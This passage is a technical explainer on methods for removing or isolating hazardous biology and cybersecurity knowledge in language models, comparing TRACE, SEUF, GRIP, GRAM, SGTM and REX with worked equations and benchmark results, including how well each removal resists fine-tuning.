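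They also found that retained text gives these experts little protection. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so its total training signal is

$$-p_f\, \bar g_f + \lambda\, p_r\, \bar g_r$$

where p_f and p_r are the shares of hazardous and retained tokens that reach the expert, the two ḡ terms are the average signals from those tokens, and λ is how much weight the developer gives to retaining knowledge. Suppose an expert processes 40% of the hazardous tokens but only 2% of the retained ones. With λ at 1, the pressure to forget counts 20 times as much as the pressure to retain. Raising λ to 20 would balance this expert but could stop others from forgetting anything. TRACE instead gives extra weight to the retained tokens that reach the neglected experts.

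In Xie and colleagues' tests, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 58.2% on MMLU after unlearning with TRACE and 49.2% with SEUF. The chat version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 55.4% with TRACE and 45.5% with SEUF. Both methods brought the average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions close to random guessing. Most of TRACE's advantage came from its choice of experts, because without the extra weighting the MMLU scores were still 57.3% for Qwen and 53.4% for DeepSeek.

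### GRIP: limiting how the router can change

GRIP, short for Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation, lets unlearning change all the experts but restricts changes to the router. It allows a change to an expert's row in the router only if the expert's score stays the same for retained tokens that use the expert:

$$\Delta r_j \cdot x = 0 \quad \text{for every retained token } x \text{ that uses expert } j$$

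The changes that satisfy this condition make up the null space of those tokens' hidden states.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and each token goes to one expert. A retained token has the hidden state (1, 0) and a hazardous token has (1, 1). Expert B's row is (1.5, 0), so B scores 1.5 on both tokens. The proposed unlearning update would add (−2, −2) to expert A's row.

| | A's row | A's score on the retained token | A's score on the hazardous token |
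|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| After the full change | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| After GRIP's version of the change | (2, −1) | 2 | 1 |

The full change sends both tokens to B. GRIP removes the part of the change along (1, 0), leaving (0, −2), so the retained token stays with A.

However, the hazardous token still moves to B, because A's score of 1 is below B's 1.5. GRIP directly protects the routing of retained text, but it limits the rerouting of hazardous text only where the two kinds of text have similar hidden states. If the hazardous token's hidden state were (2, 0), its score couldn't change at all. In the 30-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues tested, hidden states have 2,048 numbers, and the retained tokens that use a given expert typically cover only about 50 directions, so training can still change the router in about 2,000 others.

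A second condition allows an expert's score to rise on retained tokens that don't use it, as long as the score stays too low for the router to select that expert. In the four-expert layer with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, where the top two run, C's score could rise from 0 to anything below 1.

Checking every retained token at every step would take too much computation, so GRIP checks a small batch at a time. Unlearning still takes 1.71 times as long as usual. A faster version runs unlearning without restriction, then adjusts each router to restore the retained tokens' original scores as closely as possible. This takes 1.21 times as long as usual.

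### GRIP's results at two sizes

Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen1.5-MoE. They trained each model until its forgetting roughly matched the others', which makes the MMLU scores easier to compare. Routing stability is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of experts that a retained token used before and after unlearning. All rows use RMU.

| Model | Router method | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Routing stability |
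|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | None | 26 | 35 | 0.43 |
| 30 billion | SEUF | 25 | 58 | 0.89 |
| 30 billion | GRIP during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 |
| 30 billion | GRIP after training | 28 | 66 | 0.99 |
| 14.3 billion | None | 28 | 38 | 0.35 |
| 14.3 billion | SEUF | 25 | 53 | 0.87 |
| 14.3 billion | GRIP during training | 25 | 61 | 0.94 |
| 14.3 billion | GRIP after training | 27 | 63 | 0.99 |

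The original 30-billion-parameter model scored about 70% on MMLU, so GRIP preserved most of its general knowledge. When Zhu and colleagues froze that model's router instead, routing stability was 0.57 and the MMLU score was 32%, no better than without any restriction.

Stable routing doesn't guarantee that the experts still work well. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained text, lowered routing stability in the larger model to 0.21, so a typical token kept only about three of its eight experts. Adjusting the routers afterward raised stability to 0.99, but MMLU accuracy reached only 55%. The remaining loss presumably comes from damage to the experts.

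High stability also doesn't show that hazardous text still reaches its original experts, because Zhu and colleagues measured it only on retained text.

### How much knowledge remained

To see whether the models had really forgotten, Zhu and colleagues ran a worst-case test that assumes full access to a model's parameters. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 26% to 37% after ordinary unlearning, from 25% to 33% after SEUF, and from 24% to 27% after GRIP.

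A separate test that used only prompts gave average rises of 11.5 points for ordinary unlearning, 8.5 for SEUF, 4.5 for GRIP and 2.5 for a dense model. The prompts recovered at least as much as full access to the parameters did, so the worst-case test doesn't set an upper limit on what remains. Zhuang and colleagues earlier found that adversarial prompts recovered nothing from a model treated with SEUF, but they tested facts about famous people.

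GRIP differs from SEUF in how strictly it limits the router and how many experts it changes. Zhu and colleagues tested each difference separately on the larger model, repeating the worst-case test for each.

| Limit on the router | Experts changed | MMLU | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEUF's penalty | One | 58 | 8 points |
| SEUF's penalty | All that are active | 47 | 7 points |
| GRIP's constraint | One | 60 | 7 points |
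| GRIP's constraint | All that are active | 65 | 3 points |

Changing more experts under SEUF's penalty did a lot of harm and removed little extra knowledge, which fits what Zhuang and colleagues had found. Under GRIP's constraint, changing more experts removed more knowledge and did less harm.

### The edited experts stay in the model

FlexOlmo can delete the parameters that learned from a data source, whereas SEUF and GRIP overwrite values in experts that stay in the released model, so only testing can show how much of the targeted knowledge those experts still hold. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee. They also preserve the original model's routing, although a model that had never seen the hazardous text might have learned to route differently.

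Neither method creates a hazardous module that a developer could keep for vetted users and leave out of the public release. With SEUF, the developer could still store the original version of one expert and its router and swap them back in for vetted users. GRIP changes so many experts that the developer would need to keep a second full model and do any later training on both.

Further training could also bring the knowledge back. Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report checking this by fine-tuning their models after unlearning. When Jin and colleagues did so with RMU, ordinary fine-tuning largely restored the biology knowledge in two of three MoE models, even though the training data left out life science. They didn't test SEUF or GRIP, so it is unclear whether either would resist fine-tuning better.

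## GRAM: separate modules for dual-use knowledge

SEUF and GRIP try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model that has already learned it. GRAM, short for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, instead gives each dual-use subject its own small module from the start of pretraining, so that a developer can later delete the module. Virology, for example, is dual-use because it helps researchers make vaccines but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Roland and colleagues, from AE Studio and Anthropic, published the method in July 2026. They judge it mainly by how closely it matches data filtering.

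Filtering is the usual standard of comparison because a model that never saw a set of virology papers learned nothing from them that an attacker could recover. But the developer first has to identify the papers to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data. Filtering also gives each model one fixed set of knowledge, so a developer who wanted every combination of four dual-use subjects would have to train 16 models (2⁴).

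### Gradient routing: choosing which parameters learn from which text

When a model trains on a passage, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of each parameter on the prediction error. It then changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the passage. In the simplest form, the change to parameter j is

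$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where L(x) is the error on passage x, η is the step size, and mⱼ(x) is 1 if the parameter may learn from the passage and 0 if it may not.

If a virology passage gives a gradient of 0.4 for a general parameter and 0.2 for one reserved for virology, ordinary training with a step size of 0.1 changes them by −0.04 and −0.02. Multiplying the gradients by masks of 0 and 1 leaves the general parameter unchanged, while the reserved one still changes by −0.02. Both parameters help predict the passage, so the reserved one can build on general knowledge of the language.

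Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, routed learning from stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and deleted them after training. When some of the forest stories were unlabeled, deletion reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than data filtering did, although the model also got worse at other stories. DEMix did badly in the same test. Unless every forest story was labeled, deleting its forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the remaining expert had learned from the unlabeled ones and from far more text overall.

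Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. The reserved neurons learn about forests from labeled stories, so they also help predict unlabeled forest stories. That leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from.

Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing learning on 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially increased prediction error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology text (by 1.69). They then briefly retrained the model on web text and two hazardous documents, after which error was still 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous text but only 0.03 above it on web text. They acknowledge that results depend heavily on the choice of tokens, neurons and masks.

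### SGTM: stricter masks and a cost of about 5%

Cloud and colleagues masked the training signal partway through the network, which also altered the signal that reached earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), calculates the full gradient first, then blocks changes to the general parameters. Their main test used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology.

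Training on articles labeled as biology updates only the reserved parameters. The training program switches these parameters off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learns to work without them. It uses and updates all the parameters on the remaining articles, which may contain some unlabeled biology.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. One removed biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They reported each result as a compute penalty, which is how much less training compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same prediction error. They wanted a high penalty for biology.

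| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the broad filter. On general knowledge, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute (the paper also gives 6%). The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because they trained on more general text with the same compute.

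The removal also held up well against fine-tuning. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the biology in the original training data, to return to the ordinary model's level. A model trained with the broad filter needed as many, while a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that SEUF and GRIP also used, needed 13 million. But SGTM's biology error fell faster at first than that of a filtered model with similar general ability, so some of the knowledge was probably easier to recover.

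In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled text leaks into the general parameters. They trained a model on data that included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. With its reserved parameters deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish may be an easy case, though, because many of its words never appear in English text.

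SGTM has a serious drawback for a developer who wants to offer both versions of the model. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, so it would have been little use to a vetted biologist. Looser masks and more reserved neurons reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%. Deletion then raised it to 88%, which was lower than the penalty with filtering. GRAM makes a similar compromise by letting the general parameters learn from some of the dual-use text.

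### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM starts with an untrained dense transformer and adds several small feed-forward networks beside the usual one in each layer. The usual network is the core, and each added network is a module for one subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here E₁ is the core network, which is always on, so m₁ is 1. The other networks are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 or 0 for each. During training, the label on each batch of text determines what runs and what learns. These are the settings from the main test on real data, where "core" also covers attention, the embeddings and everything else that the subjects share:

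| Text in the batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
| General, 20% of the time | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology, 50% of the time | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology, 50% of the time | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

Running a random module on some general text trains the model to work with modules on or off. In a test on children's stories, leaving this step out made the core noticeably worse at general text whenever a module was on. Running a random module on every general batch made the core depend on the modules, so deleting them did more damage.

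The third row matters for safety because it means the core learns from about half of the virology batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general parameters as frozen whenever the model trains on virology. At these settings, GRAM lacks FlexOlmo's guarantee that deletion removes every parameter that learned from the data, so only testing can show how much virology the core has learned.

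A developer can freeze the core more often, but general performance gets worse. On the children's stories, never updating the core on the separate topics gave the strongest removal and the worst general performance. Always updating it gave the best performance on everything, including the topics the researchers were trying to remove.

The developer can serve a model without virology by deleting the virology module. Unlike MONET's experts, which share their parameters, a GRAM module has a separate set of parameters that the developer can leave out of a public release. The developer can also give partial access to a subject by multiplying its module's output by a number between 0 and 1, without affecting general performance.

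In GRAM, the core runs on every token, much like a very large shared expert, and the developer decides which modules are on. GRAM is not an MoE model in the usual sense, since it has no learned router and doesn't choose experts for each token. It doesn't use the experts in existing MoE models, so a developer would have to add new modules and pretrain the model again. REX, covered next, applies the same kind of masking to an MoE model that has already been trained.

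### What a compute ratio of 0.5 means

Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio, which compares it with a dense baseline model trained on all the data:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Here ℓ is a model's final prediction error on one subject, and s(ℓ) is the number of training steps the baseline took to reach that error. Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its error on virology papers is 3.2 after 5,000 steps and 3.0 at the end. If a model has an error of 3.2 with its virology module deleted, its compute ratio is 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5. Roland and colleagues describe such a model as performing as well as the baseline did halfway through its training.

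Prediction error falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so a large drop in the ratio can reflect a small change in error. If error is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power of −0.1, for instance, a model with a ratio of 0.5 has only 7% more error than the baseline, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the knowledge is gone.

### GRAM against filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt

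Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with LoRA, a cheap and widely used way to fine-tune a model. They first trained a model on general text only and froze it, then trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject. An adapter adds the product of two thin tables of numbers, B and A, to one of the model's own tables, W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In the 800-million-parameter model, each feed-forward table has about 10.2 million numbers (1,600 × 6,400). A LoRA adapter for it has about one million, as many as the matching part of a GRAM module. The frozen model has never trained on the dual-use data, so deleting the adapter restores a filtered model exactly, which is a stronger guarantee than GRAM gives.

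The other main comparison was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when given text on the unwanted subject.

These are the compute ratios for the children's stories on which Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix. The last column gives each model's score after fine-tuning on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

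| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because models can learn from other stories most of what they need to predict one about aliens. LoRA's lower score on removed topics partly reflects a weaker model overall, since LoRA also scored worst on general stories. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal of topics.

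The difference also shows in what the models write. Given the start of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the GRAM model with its alien module wrote that he met a small alien. Without the module, it wrote that he saw tiny robots working in the fields.

The models in the more realistic test had 800 million parameters and were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialized code, such as a company's private codebase. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the dual-use ones, so that a model wouldn't seem to have lost its knowledge of virology merely because it was unfamiliar with the format.

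GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects they kept, and on the subjects they removed. They also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's removal. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of five versions of the model (one with no dual-use subject and four with one each), while GRAM produced all five from a single run.

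In a test with smaller models, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and found little difference. The results depended on the training procedure rather than the shape of the module. They warn that the small amount of dual-use data and the brief training on it probably favored LoRA.

GRAM did better than LoRA when knowledge of several subjects was turned on at once. Its virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, even though it had never trained that way, while LoRA generally got worse when its adapters ran together. Anthropic counts 16 possible versions of the GRAM model, but these tests cover only six.

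### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues then hid the labels on half of the training data. GRAM ran and updated every module, along with the core, on unlabeled text. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabeled text as general. With 400-million-parameter models and all dual-use subjects removed, the compute ratios were:

| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
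| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 or less | 0.85 |

Roland and colleagues compare GRAM's score on general text with a single figure of 0.99 and don't give a separate figure for LoRA. GRAM therefore did slightly worse on general text but removed much more. The researchers suspect absorption is the reason, but they haven't tested this directly.

The comparison somewhat favors GRAM. A developer with labels for half of the data could train a classifier to label the rest instead of assuming that all unlabeled text is harmless. The researchers also scored these models only with every module deleted, so the test doesn't show whether the modules still worked well for users allowed to have them. Real labeling errors are also unlikely to be random. A classifier might consistently miss one unusual kind of virology text, and the virology module would then have no labeled examples of it to learn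 from.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, training larger models on more data. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and all three fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which can be learned from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge.

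But the compute ratio is relative to a baseline of the same size. Larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, so a falling ratio doesn't mean that a larger model with its modules deleted is less dangerous than a smaller one.

The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model scored unexpectedly high on virology, the subject it kept. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients from small groups of text before each update. The procedure they used for smaller models had weakened the modules, so they compensated by showing those models dual-use text three or four times as often. They switched to a better procedure for the largest model but kept the extra dual-use text.

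A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without the extra text, the new procedure raised GRAM's score on the retained subject from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed its score on removed subjects (0.69 compared with 0.70). The anomaly therefore probably exaggerates how well the largest model kept virology, but not how well it removed the other subjects. However, the researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so the trend at those sizes is uncertain.

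Larger models were also more resistant to fine-tuning, but the test was easier for them to pass. The simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens per removed subject, which was roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data on the subject but only 0.2% of the largest model's. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker is limited, and that one with much more data or compute could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

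### What it would take to use GRAM

Running one GRAM module adds 10% to the active feed-forward parameters, and running all four adds 40%. To keep training compute equal to the baseline's, the researchers trained GRAM on slightly less text. This overhead is small compared with four extra training runs, but GRAM doesn't save compute the way an MoE model does.

Labeling is a larger obstacle, because someone has to choose the dual-use subjects and identify enough text on each before pretraining starts. In the 800-million-parameter test, the virology module learned from a collection of virology papers, while the general text included 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages, some of which presumably discuss viruses. The test therefore shows that GRAM can isolate what a model learns from one known source, which is easier than isolating everything it knows about viruses.

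Some knowledge may be impossible to separate. Much of what someone needs to understand a dangerous virus is ordinary molecular biology, which a developer would want to keep in the core. Filtering has the same problem. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM and filtering to fail if an attacker puts the missing information in the prompt, and GRAM presumably would too.

Roland and colleagues measured only prediction error, so they don't know how well a GRAM model without its virology module would answer questions about pathogens or help plan an experiment. They also haven't tested GRAM after post-training, which could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. For instance, if the examples used to teach instruction-following included virology, the core might learn some of it.

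Using GRAM in a commercial model would take considerable work, and Roland and colleagues say leading developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used GRAM in any production models and says "we're not sure it ever will be."

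## REX: moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

REX, short for Relocating into Removable EXperts, starts from a finished MoE model, so developers don't have to pretrain a new one as they do with GRAM. It adds a few experts to every layer, trains the routers to send hazardous text to them, and deletes those experts before release. Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published the method in October 2026.

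On the biology questions in WMDP, the REX version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.8% with the added experts and 32.4% without them. Guessing would score 25%. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the score without the added experts was 42.8%. The same fine-tuning brought a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the SEUF and GRIP experiments, back to 78.3%. But the 42.8% result requires the added experts to be in place during fine-tuning, and someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them.

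### Copying the experts that process hazardous text

REX needs two collections of text. The target text covers the hazardous subject, and the general text consists of educational web pages. For each expert, REX compares how often the router selects it on each:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{target}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

Suppose expert A runs on 30% of target tokens and 28% of general tokens, while expert B runs on 12% and 2%. REX ranks B higher because its two rates differ by 10 percentage points, while A's differ by only 2, even though A processes more of the hazardous text.

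In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows in the router, so a layer of Qwen3.5 grows from 256 routed experts to 264. The originals stay in the model, but REX scales them down by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7. At full strength, they would compete with the copies for hazardous tokens, and training would take much longer. Setting them to zero would severely damage the model's general abilities.

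### Training the original experts to work without the copies

The next stage uses the same kind of masking as SGTM and GRAM, with different rules for each type of text:

| Text | Experts the router can choose | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Target | All | Added experts and routers |
| General | Original experts only | Original experts and routers |

Attention, the embeddings and any shared experts stay frozen. Because the original experts no longer learn from hazardous text, general training should gradually overwrite their knowledge of it. Continued training normally makes a model forget things that are missing from the new data, and REX is meant to use that effect to remove knowledge of one subject.

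In four of the six tests, including biology on Qwen3.5, the researchers set the learning rate of the added experts to zero, so those experts learned nothing new at this stage. "Relocating" knowledge in these tests therefore meant copying it, weakening the originals, and changing the routing.

### Two losses that steer the router

REX adds two terms to the training loss. The mass loss controls how much of the routing weight goes to the added experts. If z̄ is their average share in a batch, the loss is

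$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - \bar z) & \text{on target text} \\ \lambda_s \max(0,\ \bar z - \tau_s) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

On Qwen3.5, the floor τₕ is 0.75, the ceiling τₛ is 0.02, and the loss weights λₕ and λₛ are 6 and 1. If the added experts get 60% of the routing weight on a batch of target text, the loss is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60), or 0.9. It falls to zero once they get 75%.

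A small share of the weight can still mean that the router selects an added expert on general text. The rank loss discourages this by keeping the added experts' scores below the cut-off for selection:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \text{average of } \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big) \text{ over general tokens}$$

Here s_K is the K-th highest score among the original experts, h_max is the highest score among the added ones, and δ is a safety margin of 0.1. In the earlier layer with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, where the top two experts run, the cut-off is 1. If the highest score among the added experts is 0.95, it is only 0.05 below the cut-off, so the loss is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. Below 0.9, the loss is zero. The model needs this training because REX stops blocking the added experts on general text after this stage, and the router then has to avoid them by itself.

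On biology text, the added experts' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models. On cybersecurity text, which had much less training data, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. But in the biology test on Intern-S2, a model designed for scientific work, the added experts still got 20% of the weight on general text, ten times the 2% ceiling.

### Deleting the copies and cleaning up with RMU

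The developer now removes the added experts and their router rows from the model and stores them elsewhere. On Qwen3.5, this lowered the biology score from 81.8% to 62.9%, still far above guessing. The remaining knowledge could be in the original experts or in the parts that REX froze, such as attention.

To lower the score further, REX applies RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, to the experts that remain. RMU comes from the same research as the test questions, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The version in REX minimizes

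$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}} \lVert \phi(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{general}} \lVert \phi(t) - \phi_{\text{before}}(t) \rVert^2$$

φ(t) is the hidden state of token t at one chosen layer, and φ_before(t) is what it was before the cleanup. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect general text.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 300. RMU pushes the hidden state of every hazardous token toward cu, or (180, 240), whatever the token means, so later layers get little useful information. It also keeps hidden states for general text close to their original values. An early version of Li and colleagues' method calculated a more meaningful direction by comparing prompts that told the model it was a novice or an expert in a dangerous topic.

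The cleanup changes experts in three layers, usually the seventh through the ninth, and leaves all other layers unchanged.

### Fine-tuning with the copies back in place

A developer usually trains a model further before release, for instance to follow instructions, and this training can undo unlearning. REX restores the stored experts before fine-tuning the full model, then deletes them again. The router should keep sending hazardous tokens to the added experts, so deleting those experts should also remove what the model learned from those tokens.

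REX gives the developer two versions of the model from one training run, a full version for vetted users and a public version without the added experts. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement, in which approved researchers would use the original model and everyone else would use an unlearned one.

### Results on three models

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, separately for biology and cybersecurity. These are the WMDP scores, and the last two columns show scores after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions and responses.

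| Test | Original model | REX, full version | REX, public version | Public version after fine-tuning | RMU alone after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 51.2 |
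| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 |

REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all six tests, but its advantage varied widely. On Gemma's cybersecurity questions, it beat the next best method by only 1.5 points. Intern-S2's biology score climbed back to 55.0%, regaining about half of the original model's margin above guessing.

The fine-tuning data left out life science, so the RMU models can hardly have relearned biology from it. Most of the knowledge must still have been in their parameters.

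The full version is also worse than the original at biology, the subject vetted users would want it for. On Intern-S2, it scored more than 21 points lower. Fine-tuning raised its score to 78.6%, but the original model reached 84.5% after the same fine-tuning.

### Nine unlearning methods for comparison

The researchers compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including RMU. These are the results for biology on Qwen3.5. A model counts as collapsed if its score on any of four general tests fell below half of the original model's.

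| Method | What it does with hazardous text | WMDP after unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Makes predictions worse | 25.0 (collapsed) | – |
| Gradient difference | Does the same while training on general text | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| WGA | Puts most pressure on tokens that the model still predicts well | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| SatImp | Does the same, with less pressure on near-certain tokens | 80.4 | 82.7 |
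| CEU | Trains on the model's own predictions with the right token left out | 81.2 (collapsed) | – |
| NPO | Makes the text less likely than it was in the original model | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| SimNPO | Does the same without comparing to the original model | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| PDU | Flattens predictions while limiting error on general text | 47.8 | 81.8 |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states in a random direction | 44.1 | 78.3 |
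| REX | Routes the text to added experts, deletes them, then applies RMU | 32.4 | 42.8 |

Most of these methods barely worked on this model, so the comparisons that matter are with RMU and PDU. Both lost nearly all their effect after fine-tuning.

A low score just after unlearning did not reliably predict a low score after fine-tuning. On biology questions, Gemma scored 28.6% after unlearning with gradient difference and 29.2% with RMU, both lower than the 33.6% with REX. After fine-tuning, the scores were 77.4% for gradient difference, 60.8% for RMU and 41.3% for REX.

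### How much the deletion contributes

To check that deleting any eight experts per layer wouldn't have the same effect, the researchers deleted random original experts from Intern-S2 before the cleanup, and repeated this five times. The biology score averaged 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% with every expert in place. Deleting the added experts instead lowered it to 64.3%. The MMLU score was almost the same either way.

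This rules out the simplest objection, but a stricter test would compare experts that receive similar routing weight. The added experts receive most of the routing weight on biology text, whereas eight random experts out of 264 would receive about 3% on average. Deleting eight original experts that the router often selects for biology would show whether heavy use alone explains the drop.

The researchers also left out parts of the training on Intern-S2 and measured the biology score after deletion, again before the cleanup:

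| Training | Biology score after deletion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.3 | 82.3 |
| Added experts not blocked on general text | 65.9 | 82.2 |
| No routing losses | 70.2 | 83.6 |
| Neither, only the masks on learning | 68.4 | 83.3 |

The routing losses clearly help, but the evidence for blocking the added experts is weaker. Blocking them gives a 1.6-point benefit, which is small given the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,273-question test. Without the routing losses, blocking the added experts even left slightly more knowledge behind.

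Another set of tests separates the contributions of deletion and RMU. These are the biology scores:

| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning without the added experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
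| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning with the added experts and deleting them again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

RMU lowers the scores more than deletion does, but much of its effect is temporary. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 without the added experts, its score returned to 63.0%, almost exactly its score after deletion alone. The same happened with Intern-S2. In both models, fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU's effect and left only that of the deletion.

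The main result is that putting the added experts back raises Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. But before the cleanup, removing the same experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points, compared with 48.4 afterward. The original experts may have held a second copy of the knowledge, which RMU then erased. Or the knowledge may still be in the remaining parameters, and the added experts let hazardous tokens bypass the parameters that RMU distorted. The recovery to 63.0% after fine-tuning on text without life science favors the second explanation.

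### What REX costs in other abilities

According to the paper's abstract, MMLU changes by less than 3 points on Qwen3.5. This is the difference between the full and public versions of the modified model, which scored 80.1% and 77.2%. The original model scored 82.4%, so the total loss from the original to the public version is 5.2 points.

Most of the loss is in subjects close to the one REX removes. Jin and colleagues scored ten biology and health subjects separately for the biology tests and four computer science subjects for the cybersecurity tests.

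| Test | All of MMLU, original → public | Related subjects, original → public | Related subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 82.4 → 77.2 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 72.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 85.0 → 81.0 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 74.3 → 68.7 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 82.4 → 80.7 | 81.8 → 58.5 | 65.3 |
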